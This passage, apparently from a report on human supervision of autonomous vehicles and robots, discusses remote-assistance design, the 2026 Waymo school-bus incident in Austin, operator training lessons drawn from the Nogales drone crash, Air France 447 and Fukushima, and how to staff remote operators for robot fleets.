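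The robot should also withdraw a request it no longer needs. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. If old requests stay on the screen, agents will spend time on cars that have already left.

### Mode confusion, alarm overload and automation bias

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode the machine is in, and so misjudges what it will do or how it will respond to their input. The pilots of the Boeing 777 at San Francisco thought the autothrottle was still holding their speed. In a handoff, the operator may be wrong about who has control. They may also mistake a command for a suggestion, or the reverse, if the same tap on a map suggests a route in one mode and commits the vehicle to it in another.

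Designers can reduce mode confusion by using fewer modes and signalling each change where the operator is already looking. They can also label buttons with their consequences, since an operator is less likely to misunderstand "Let the car go" than "No".

Alarm overload means that operators receive more signals than they can assess, or so many unimportant ones that they stop assessing them properly. Waymo's letter to Markey says its cars may contact an agent even when they could proceed confidently, as an additional safeguard. These extra requests can contribute to alarm overload. If an agent answers 60 requests an hour and the car would have been right without help in 57 of them, the agent learns that the answer seldom matters, and the three requests in which it does matter look like the others.

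A display can distinguish requests by stating the stakes of each, for example that the car will drive past a possible school bus if the operator answers "No". It can also merge requests that have the same cause. If a blocked corridor stops five hospital robots, the operator needs one request that lists all five.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Suppose a machine's suggestions are wrong 2 per cent of the time, and an operator who checks them misses 2 per cent of the wrong ones. If the operator checks every suggestion, an error goes uncorrected in 0.04 per cent of cases. If the operator checks only half and accepts the rest, the figure is 1.02 per cent, about 25 times as high.

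This bias is a particular concern when the operator's job is to approve what the vehicle proposes. A designer can ask for the operator's own judgement before showing the machine's suggestion, but this slows every case, including the large majority in which the suggestion was right. Onnasch and colleagues' result for automation that also chooses actions gives some indirect support to the slower method, though their meta-analysis did not compare ways of wording a request.

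### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was picking up pupils, after a remote agent wrongly answered a question about the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its preliminary account in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., the westbound bus was stopped in the right lane of an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that swing out from the driver's side. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight, and the weather was clear and the road dry.

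An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, in the lane to the Waymo's right, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

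The agent's answer was wrong, and the car moved off after receiving it. The NTSB has not determined why the agent gave that answer or why the software acted on it. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes further than the investigators have. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and cautioned against predicting its analysis of the causes.

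One possible explanation is that the agent had a poor picture. A strobing light is dark for part of every cycle, so it can look switched off in a still image or jerky video, and the angle or distance may have made the stop arms hard to see. School Bus Fleet, citing the television station KXAN, reports that Waymo was planning tests with the school district to better understand the buses' lighting patterns. This suggests that the company considered the lights relevant, but not that they caused this error. Agents can rewind the video, but the NTSB does not say whether this one did, or what was on the screen.

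Delay seems a weaker explanation, unless the video froze. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. But the agent was in Michigan, and Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres. The Waymo sent the prompt after it had stopped for the bus and three cars had passed. Video showing the bus without its signals on would probably have been many seconds old by then. The NTSB does not report the transmission delay or the agent's response time.

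The prompt's wording may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could therefore mean that it was another kind of vehicle, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent could see no signals. Only the second meaning establishes that the lights were off. The prompt does not mention the stop arms. It also reads as a request to identify something in a picture, although the car treated the answer as grounds for driving on. The NTSB does not report whether the screen explained that the answer would be used this way.

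Training or working conditions could also have contributed. Waymo says its agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before handling it live, and that it judges their performance by correctness and handling time. Timing agents might encourage them to answer before checking the video again, but nothing published shows that this happened in Austin.

The other traffic may also have misled the agent. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent replied, and seeing other drivers keep going can suggest that there is no reason to stop. Simple automation bias explains the error less well. If the prompt implied that the car had detected a possible school bus with active signals, the agent rejected that suggestion. The agent could still have taken the car's uncertainty as a sign that the signals were unclear.

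### Five ways to ask about the bus

A yes/no question is quick to answer and easy for software to use. It works when each answer has only one meaning and the operator can see the evidence clearly. Splitting the Austin prompt into two questions would have removed one ambiguity but required another click. Asking "Are the stop arms folded and the red lights off?" would have been safer still, because a hurried or doubtful "No" would have kept the car where it was.

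A request can instead require the agent to describe the evidence. The agent might select what the red lights are doing, then whether the stop arms are out, folded or hidden, and the software would work out from these answers whether the car may go. An agent who can't see the arms would have to say so. The form takes longer to complete, and people who fill it in many times a day may start clicking through it from habit. The Arizona broadcaster ABC15 reports that Waymo's cars can already send multiple-choice questions, so this kind of format is at least practical.

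An "unsure" option lets the agent avoid guessing. Choosing it needs to have a safe result, such as keeping the car stopped and passing the request to a senior colleague. The option will catch answers the agent doubts, but not mistakes made with confidence. Agents will also avoid it if using it counts against them. Waymo told Markey that it withdraws an agent's certification instantly for mistakes, which makes choosing "unsure" safer for the agent than guessing, but only if agents aren't penalised for its effect on their handling times.

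For a second opinion, another agent answers the same question without seeing the first answer. Doing this for every request would double the work, so a company might require it only for answers that would release the car. The main limitation is that both agents see the same video, so glare that hides the stop arms from one will probably hide them from the other.

With a machine veto, the car does not act on an operator's answer that conflicts with its own sensor data. This takes extra staff time only when the two conflict. But the car requests help because its sensor data is inconclusive, and the sensors may be least reliable in those cases.

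Suppose cars send 1,000 requests about stopped buses, and the signals are active in 500 of those cases. With a yes/no question, agents take five seconds to answer and wrongly release the car in 1 per cent of the active cases. The table compares what each alternative would add, using invented figures.

| Design | Assumption | Extra staff time | Wrong releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes/no question** | As above | None | 5 |
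| **Describing the evidence** | 12 seconds per answer; half as many errors | 117 minutes | 2.5 |
| **"Unsure" option** | Agents use it 80 times, including for 3 of the 5 errors; each referral takes 20 seconds | 27 minutes | 2 |
| **Second opinion before release** | The second agent repeats 40% of the first one's errors | 42 minutes | 2 |
| **Machine veto** | The car blocks 80% of wrong releases and 5% of correct ones; each takes 20 seconds to sort out | 10 minutes | 1 |

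The veto does best only because the example assumes that the sensors catch four out of five errors. If they caught one in five, four wrong releases would remain and the veto would be the least effective of the additions. To measure such rates, a company would have to test its own agents on recorded scenes for which it knows the right answer. The KnowNo experiments can't provide these rates because they treated the person's answers as correct.

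The comparison also shows when a human answer needs further checks. With the yes/no question, 505 cars receive permission to go, and five of them (about 1 per cent) should not. Suppose that passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1 per cent. A second opinion reduces that chance to 0.4 per cent and the veto reduces it to 0.2 per cent, so neither is enough alone. Together they would reduce it to about 0.08 per cent if the sensors caught errors made by both agents as often as other errors, but glare could easily make that assumption false.

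A car that has already stopped can wait until the bus retracts its stop arms or moves off, instead of requesting help immediately. It might request help only after several minutes, when a breakdown or a faulty signal has become more likely. The agent would then be dealing with a real obstruction and could telephone the school district or send someone to look. Waiting would be hazardous in some road positions, but in Austin the car was facing a bus that would normally have left shortly.

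### What a veto can catch

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora's lorries act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Zoox said its robotaxi would not follow guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the operator's picture was out of date. Waymo gave an example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

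The car has to check different things in the two kinds of case. In the cyclist example, it can compare the suggested path with the moving objects it has detected. The path past the school bus may have been physically clear, but the lights and stop arms meant that the car should not pass. Waymo says in its letter that its system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. An answer to a factual question is not a path suggestion, and a collision check would not necessarily detect a false answer. The NTSB has not reported whether any check took place.

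A veto that covers traffic rules as well as collisions would have to compare each of the operator's answers with the car's own evidence. If the car has detected an extended stop arm with moderate confidence, a bare "No" from the operator should not be enough to override the detection. The car should stay still and show the operator the disputed part of the image. It should also explain any refusal, because an operator who sees only that the car hasn't moved may repeat the instruction or look for another command that makes it go.

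Somebody must eventually be able to overrule the veto, because a sensor may keep reporting a stop arm that isn't there. Overruling it could require a second person, a clear reason and a low speed. The car needs much less evidence to accept an instruction to stay stopped in a safe place than to accept an instruction to move.

### Giving control back

The agent in Austin returned the decision to the car with one word. Returning control is harder when an operator has driven a robot or moved its arm, because the robot may not know what has changed in the meantime. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) describes this problem for robots in space. An astronaut might forget to secure a fastener that the robot expects to find fastened or, more often, put down a tool at a slightly different angle than the robot expects. In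 either case, the robot resumes work with wrong information about its surroundings or the task.

Their remedy was to keep the robot's monitoring software running while the person had control. The software checked whether the person had completed a step, as it normally did for the robot. If the usual sensor could not detect the person's action, the robot could use another, such as a camera pointed at a switch the person had to throw by hand.

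In a simulated space station, a robot with several arms was loading a light. The operator took over the grasping step and mistakenly commanded the right arm instead of the left. The right arm picked up a fire extinguisher. The robot was waiting for the left arm to grasp the light, so it did not go on to the next step. The operator noticed, grasped the light with the left arm and gave control back, and the robot put the light away.

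The robot's instructions for a human-controlled grasp included checking every other arm that could have picked something up, so it detected that its right arm was still holding the extinguisher. The operator could therefore tell the robot to empty that arm, and it put the extinguisher away as well. Without the check, the robot might have begun its next task with the extinguisher still in its grip.

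Checking everything after every handoff would take too long, so Kortenkamp and colleagues had the robot recheck only what the person's actions were likely to have affected. They added periodic checks for unexpected changes, and concluded that the person must also be able to report changes that the robot cannot sense. In one mode, the robot asked before every basic action who should carry it out. They recognised that so many questions were a burden, and wanted operators to be able to approve a group of steps at once and choose where the robot would stop and ask again.

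Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a similar way to return a road vehicle from remote driving to self-driving. The operator requests self-driving, and the vehicle checks its confidence before it approves the request and resumes. The operator then watches the vehicle until both sides disconnect.

Handoffs in either direction need an explicit acknowledgement. Airline pilots do this aloud, with one saying "I have control" and the other replying "You have control". When a robot hands over to a remote driver, it should keep control until the driver has confirmed that the video is live, that they understand the request and that they are ready to drive. The robot checks the connection and the driver's controls, then transfers control and confirms the transfer on the screen. Pressing a button to silence the alert should not count as acceptance.

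When returning control to the robot, the operator reports what it could not have sensed, such as a road worker's promise to keep a gate open. The robot checks its position, its equipment and the space around it, then displays its first planned action. If the planned route leads back towards the obstacle, the operator can correct the route before the robot moves. The operator keeps control until the robot confirms that it has taken over. A robot that fails its checks should refuse control and display the reason.

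The last confirmation may get lost over a radio link. If a robot sends "I have control" and the message never arrives, the robot will start to drive while the operator believes they are still driving. Another acknowledgement doesn't solve this, because it could get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

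Engineers can still limit the danger from this uncertainty, for example by letting the operator's control expire unless their console renews it every half second. If the renewals stop, the robot brakes. At 10 mph it travels about 2.2 metres in that half second, plus its braking distance. Tesla's reply describes similar precautions. Its operators can begin direct control only when the car is stationary, and the system checks the connection and the state of the car before it accepts a command.

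A remote assistant's answer also needs a rule for when it expires. A report that the lane ahead is closed may hold for an hour, but an answer about a bus's signals may be out of date within seconds. Whatever the assistant answered, the car should keep checking as it starts to move and stop again if it detects a stop arm or a child stepping out. These checks matter beyond the one morning in Austin because NHTSA is examining violations around school buses that occurred after Waymo's earlier software fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

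## Training operators for conditions they rarely meet

Operators learn from ordinary work about the conditions they meet often. Suppose a remote assistant answers 80,000 requests a year, or about 45 an hour, and one request in 100,000 involves a school bus with a jammed stop arm. The assistant will meet that condition 0.8 times a year on average. If such requests arrive at random, the chance of meeting none is e^−0.8, or about 45 per cent, in one year and about 20 per cent in two. After three months in the job, an assistant has only an 18 per cent chance of having seen one.

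The company's assistants together meet rare conditions far more often than any one of them does. Fifty assistants would meet the jammed stop arm about 40 times a year between them, which is enough to build exercises from recordings. A condition that occurs in one request in 10 million would reach the team only once every two and a half years, so the company would have to invent the exercise.

There are also many different rare conditions. If 500 of them each make up one request in 100,000, an assistant will meet nearly two such requests a day, but will see about four-fifths of the conditions at most once in a year. A course therefore can't cover them all case by case. It has to concentrate on skills that apply to many conditions, and on the few responses that operators must get exactly right.

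### What to teach

The table applies this to the invented hospital robots. Its exercises are also invented.

| Subject | Why ordinary work doesn't teach it | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| **System limits** | The robot usually copes, so its blind spots stay hidden | Predict which of ten recorded obstacles the robot will miss, such as a hanging drip line |
| **Diagnosis** | Most requests have one of a few familiar causes | Find out why a robot has stopped when the message gives only a consequence, such as "Route unavailable" |
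| **Manual skill** | The robot does the moving | Lift engineer: roll a loaded robot out of a lift by hand |
| **Procedures** | People forget steps they seldom use | Restart the robots after a fire alarm when the display shows one of them in the wrong place |
| **Refusal and escalation** | Most requests have an answer, and a quick one is welcome | Refuse a manager who wants the robots restarted before the fire officer's all-clear |

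How much training operators need in each subject depends on their job. A remote assistant who can never drive the vehicle doesn't need steering practice, but a remote driver does. Every operator needs to practise declining a handoff and calling someone better placed, which they should do when they cannot see enough to answer.

### The drone that lost its engine in a handoff

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The pilot, an employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station at an army airfield. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP traced the crash to a transfer of control between two consoles.

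The drone had two almost identical control consoles. Normally, the pilot flew it from one while a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the other. Each console had a lever that controlled the engine's fuel valve when that console was flying the drone, and the camera's iris when it was working the camera. On the flying console, moving the lever forward opened the fuel valve and moving it to the middle closed it. On the camera console, the lever usually sat in the middle.

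The pilot had just begun his second stint of the night when his console froze. The checklist required him to match the camera console's levers to his own before switching control to it. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the factual report, records that he was in a "hurry" and did not match them. A lever on the camera console was in the middle position, so switching control shut off the fuel.

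The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the camera console did not normally show engine data, and the station used one warning tone for every fault. A technician heard the tone and thought it meant they had lost a satellite link. The pilot then shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link procedure, in which the drone was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until contact returned. This procedure required the engine, which had just stopped, so the drone glided down until the ground station's radio could no longer reach it. The NTSB judged that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

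His training had clear gaps. He had flown the Predator A for 519 hours but the Predator B for only 27, and the Predator A's console has no such lever. CBP required 200 hours on crewed aircraft and 200 on drones, but set no minimum for any particular model. The pilot's syllabus mentioned emergency procedures without specifying which ones, and his flying record did not list any that he had practised. CBP had approved him to fly the Predator B on condition that an instructor was in the ground station, but the instructor was in another building, and the pilot called him by mobile phone during the emergency. The NTSB included the unused checklist and the absent instructor in the probable cause.

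A better-trained pilot would probably have matched the levers, but the design let one missed step stop the engine. In 2004 the same mistake had shut down the engine of a similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard, whose crew restarted it. One change to the ground station proposed after the Nogales crash was to block transfers of control while the levers were in different positions.

The organisation was also used to consoles freezing. A log listed nine freezes in three months, including two before take-off on the day of the accident. Staff restarted the equipment each time without finding the cause. Before the last flight they swapped the main processor boards between the consoles, which could have moved the fault to the backup.

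Nine in three months is a rate of 36 a year. If each had forced a switch in flight, and well-trained pilots missed the lever once in 100 switches (an invented rate), CBP could have expected an engine shutdown about every three years. A working block would prevent such shutdowns even when the pilot was hurried, and repairing the consoles would remove most of the reasons to switch.

Air traffic controllers were also badly prepared. Their mandatory training on the drone's operating conditions was a 30-minute briefing and a slide presentation. In a separate letter to the US aviation regulator, also entitled *Safety Recommendation* (NTSB, 2007), investigators found that the controllers did not know the drone's lost-link route. They expected it to fly home, as it had after earlier lost links, and did not know where it was for nearly three hours. More training on the published route would not have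 helped, because CBP had changed the route without telling them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's civil aviation investigator, reconstructed the flight's last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. At 2:10:05 the speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to take over. Keeping the aircraft level required only moderate corrections, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

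In less than a minute the aircraft was outside the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly. It stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28. The left-hand speed display had been wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for 61 seconds at most.

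Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had experienced stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for another Airbus model. Those sessions simulated flight at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew the warning was coming and had prepared their response. At cruising altitude, the wings' normal angle to the airflow is much closer to the angle at which they stall. Air France's manual explained the physics of high-altitude flight in 38 pages, but the BEA took the climb as a likely sign that the crew had not absorbed this material well enough.

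Their simulator training on unreliable airspeed had also been simpler than the real event. In the exercise, the displays disagreed without setting off any warnings. On the night of the accident, messages and sounds came in rapid succession, and the crew did not connect them with the procedure they knew.

The cockpit displays and alerts made the diagnosis harder. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but none showed that the computers had rejected the speed data. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of display bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times, and at some points the bars indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

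The stall warning became misleading at low speed. The software treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped even though the stall continued. When the pilot lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. A pilot learning from that feedback would have wrongly learnt to raise the nose in a stall.

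The airline, Airbus and the regulators knew that ice had blocked Pitot probes in earlier cases. They concentrated on replacing the probes and relied on the unreliable-airspeed procedure to cover the remaining risk, although crews in those cases had repeatedly failed to apply it. Other crews had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so the BEA thought another crew might well have failed to react when the warning first sounded briefly.

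The BEA's slides on the causes (2012) list the lack of high-altitude training among several factors that acted together. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the BEA asked the European regulator to make simulators reproduce abnormal situations more realistically and to include the effects of surprise in training scenarios. Without surprise, pilots know which failure is coming and don't have to work out what has happened, so more hours of the old exercises would not have fixed this weakness.

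### The robots at Fukushima

After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, military-grade robots went into the buildings to look for damage and measure radiation. Chiou and colleagues write that plant workers operated the robots after only brief training, often for many hours at a time in hazmat suits, and that some had to keep working while their radiation alarms went off.

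This account is second-hand and doesn't count the operators' errors, so it can't show how many errors longer training would have prevented. The workers presumably knew the buildings better than visiting robot specialists would have, which was a good reason to choose them, but an emergency was a poor time to start teaching them. More practice at a desk would not have prepared them for the suits or the alarms. A plant that keeps rescue robots can choose its operators in advance and have them practise in full protective clothing.

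The robots had various autonomous functions that might have relieved tired operators, but the people in charge did not trust these functions and had the workers control the robots entirely by hand. This choice meant that the operators needed more skill. It may have been justified in a wrecked building that no designer had planned for, but somebody needed to test the autonomous functions and train people to use them before the accident.

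The disaster was one reason DARPA, the US defence research agency, organised a contest for rescue robots. At the finals in 2015, remote operators directed robots, many of them humanoid, through tasks such as driving a vehicle, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. The organisers deliberately degraded the communication link during some tasks. Boston Engineering led a study that compared the teams' methods and results.

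Highly trained teams that simulated the robot's movements before carrying them out were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams without these advantages. The amount of autonomy a team used had little connection with its success. But the researchers did not assign teams to different kinds of training, so the well-trained teams may also have had better robots or more money. The comparison also does not separate the effect of training from that of simulation, which is a feature of the control software. Many of the operators had helped to develop the systems they used, an advantage that a plant worker with a borrowed robot would not have.

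### What surgical robots add

If a surgical robot such as Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci fails mid-operation, the surgical team faces a similar handoff. They must restart the robot, finish the operation without it, or postpone the rest. The da Vinci is not semi-autonomous, however, because it moves only as the surgeon directs.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. In about 7 per cent of the cases, the team converted the operation to a non-robotic technique. From 2007, the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed fairly constant, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures.

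Heart, chest, head and neck surgery had a rate of reported injuries, deaths and conversions more than twice that of gynaecology and urology, where surgeons use robots most. Surgeons' greater practice in those two fields may explain part of the difference, but heart surgery is also inherently riskier. Hospitals and manufacturers don't report every event, and the reports don't systematically record how much training the surgeon had. The data therefore show that surgical teams need to practise conversions and restarts, but not how many injuries poor training caused.

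A lawsuit in Washington State concerned who needs to know a machine's limits. In 2008 a urologist used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The urologist had done two such operations under a supervising surgeon, and this was his first without one. Intuitive, the robot's manufacturer, had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 for their early cases, and Taylor's was 39. The surgeon had to convert to open surgery. Taylor suffered serious complications and died about four years later.

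In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court overturned a jury verdict in favour of the robot's manufacturer, Intuitive, and ordered a new trial. It held that the judge should have told the jury that the company had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, so it needed to know the risks when it set its requirements. The court did not find that the surgeon's training was inadequate, or that a manufacturer must ensure that every user is competent.

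The court's reasoning is useful outside medicine because an organisation that authorises an operator has to know what the operator is not yet ready for. At Nogales, CBP knew that its pilot still needed an instructor beside him but let him fly without one.

### Which skills fade, and which kind of practice helps

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Performance on these tasks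 was linked to how often the pilots' thoughts had wandered while the automation was flying.

This finding qualifies Bainbridge's warning about the loss of manual skill. An airline that only schedules more hand-flying may be maintaining the skill that pilots retain best. The co-pilots of Air France 447 needed to recognise a failure and anticipate its effects as well as handle the controls. However, the study tested a small group of pilots at one point in their careers, so it did not measure how fast either skill declined.

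Research outside aviation suggests a similar pattern. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people performed on average 1.4 standard deviations worse than before. If scores follow a bell curve, about 92 per cent of people had originally scored higher than the average person did after the gap. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

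In the best experiment on surprise, reported in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018), 20 pilots learnt to deal with control problems in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised the failures in a predictable, unvarying way, while the other ten practised them in an unpredictable and varied way. All 20 then had to apply what they had learnt in a surprise scenario.

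The group with unpredictable exercises took longer to identify the failures during practice, but understood the problem better and performed better in the surprise test. The two groups did not differ significantly in the control tests, which makes it less likely that one group simply had better pilots. A training department that judged the courses by how smoothly practice went would have chosen the less effective one.

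With only ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The surprise test also came soon after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last until the next annual check. The research on standby drivers has the same gap, because it measured the benefit of practice mostly within a single experiment.

### How often to repeat the training

A company has to measure how quickly its own operators forget. Suppose that 95 per cent of remote assistants handle the jammed stop arm correctly straight after practice, and that t months later the percentage is

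60 + 35 × 0.5^(t/6).

After a year without practice, an operator would correctly handle about 69 per cent of requests from robots in rare conditions. Averaged over time, the figure would be about 79 per cent with annual practice and 90 per cent with practice every three months. The team of 50 receives 40 such requests a year, so switching from annual to quarterly practice would reduce the expected number of errors from about 8.4 to 4.2 a year. If each session takes an hour, the 150 extra sessions would require about 35 hours of staff time for each error avoided.

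For the condition that makes up one request in 10 million, the same sessions would take about 3,500 hours for each error avoided. This could still be worthwhile if an error would probably kill someone. Otherwise, the company should improve the fallback or spend the time on exercises in diagnosis or refusal that help with many conditions.

The company can also add practice to ordinary work. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of harmless bags. A remote assistance system could make one in every 1,000 requests a recording. Each assistant would receive 80 recordings a year, which would take about 13 minutes in total at ten seconds each. The software should tell the assistant immediately whether the answer was right, and it must never send that answer to a vehicle. It should stop inserting recordings while real requests are waiting.

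This method suits short questions about a scene, but not long emergencies. A remote driver needs simulator sessions in which the instructor varies the failure, its timing and the information on the screen. In some sessions nothing should go wrong, or the operator will learn to expect a failure every time. In others the operator should need to refuse control, because one who practises only successful takeovers may come to assume they should accept every request.

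### When training is the wrong remedy

Retraining an operator after an error usually costs less than redesigning the machine, so organisations may choose it too readily. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, the safety researchers Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that training, like automation, can worsen the problem it was meant to solve. They say engineers came to see people as unreliable machine parts, then used training to make them behave more like machines.

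They borrow a comparison with Procrustes, the innkeeper of Greek legend who stretched short guests to fit his iron bed and cut the legs of tall ones. Training can make people "shorter" by teaching them to do only what the designers specified, or "longer" by extending what they can do.

Their main objection is to the first kind. Written procedures describe work as somebody imagined it, and real work always differs, so people adapt. In one study that Hollnagel and Dekker cite, anaesthetic teams with a new patient monitor had to go through an elaborate set-up before each operation to get a usable display. If training discourages such adaptations, the faults in the design remain and nobody compensates for them. Hollnagel and Dekker add that breaking the rules can sometimes be safer than following them, particularly in unforeseen situations. Like Bainbridge, they see a contradiction in wanting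 a worker who is obedient most of the time and creative when necessary, and they say that design processes barely provide for the creativity.

The Nogales accident supports only part of this argument. The checklist was correct, and the pilot stopped the engine by not following it exactly, so adaptation can also cause an accident. But drilling pilots in the checklist alone would still have left CBP with a lever that had two functions and consoles that kept freezing.

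Hollnagel and Dekker largely accept the main objection to their view, which is that no design can remove the need for some skills. They acknowledge that few people could fly a modern aircraft or control a nuclear power plant without long, specialised training. They also criticise Boeing for insisting that pilots who moved from earlier 737s to the 737 MAX needed no further training. The MAX had software that could push the nose down, and the pilots did not know it existed. Two of the aircraft crashed. Training could have helped the pilots prepare for that behaviour, though it would not have excused the design.

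Hollnagel and Dekker's paper is an essay, so it does not measure how often training fails, and it gives no rule for choosing between training and redesign. The accidents suggest that where a designer can make an error impossible at a reasonable cost, as with the mismatched levers, doing so is better than relying on an operator to avoid it every time. They also suggest that training is necessary where the machine can't safely stop and nobody can list all the causes of trouble in advance. An airline pilot, for example, has to recognise a stall whatever led to it.

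Many cases need both clear information and a skilled operator. A clear message that the airspeed was unreliable would have made the diagnosis easier for the crew of Air France 447, but they would still have had to fly the aircraft by hand. The kind of training also matters. A simulator session in which everyone knows the failure and the answer tends to reduce the range of problems pilots can handle, while the varied practice in Landman and colleagues' experiment increased it.

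Hollnagel and Dekker also recommend asking the people who do the work where the design gets in their way. One of their questions is "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to make the system work. If CBP had asked its Predator pilots this, one might have pointed out that the lever on the backup console normally rested in the position that cut off the fuel.

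## Staffing remote support for many robots

A company also has to decide how many trained operators to have on duty. With one operator per robot, every request would get an immediate answer, but automation would save hardly any labour. Sharing each operator among many robots saves labour, but it works only if the robots don't all need help at once.

### How many robots one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can serve effectively. It depends mainly on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

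FO = NT/IT + 1.

If a delivery robot works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the operator has time to help 60 other robots before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is 61.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divide activity time by interaction time. Activity time runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives the next command, so it includes time when the robot is making progress while the operator attends to it. A car moves almost the whole time its driver is steering and can't be neglected for long, so one person can drive only one car. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, which gives a very high fan-out.

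The researchers switched to activity time because their first measurements of neglect time were too high. They had given simulated robots random destinations and timed how long each one ran before it arrived or got stuck. In actual use, operators stepped in sooner, redirecting robots that were heading for a dead end and giving shorter instructions to robots they didn't trust to get around obstacles. Neglect time therefore depends on the operator's trust as well as the robot's ability.

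Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, working out that robot's situation, solving the problem and entering the command. The first two parts probably take longer as the number of robots grows, so a fan-out calculated from tests with one robot will be too high for a team of 20.

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

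FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

A robot may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. In the delivery example, an average wait of 30 seconds cuts the fan-out from 61 to 31. Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Including the waits lowered their predictions of fan-out by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators had lost situation awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and left only exceptions to the operator, the prediction fell by 36 per cent.

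A remote assistant who answers requests does not have to notice which robot needs help if the robot detects its own problem, but requests can still queue. The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the operator is busy all the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The formula also uses averages and treats the robots as independent, which they are not in an emergency.

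### A queue with 3,000 robots and 70 operators

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Companies don't publish how often their vehicles request help or how long each request takes to handle, so the rates in this example are invented and the results are not estimates of Waymo's performance.

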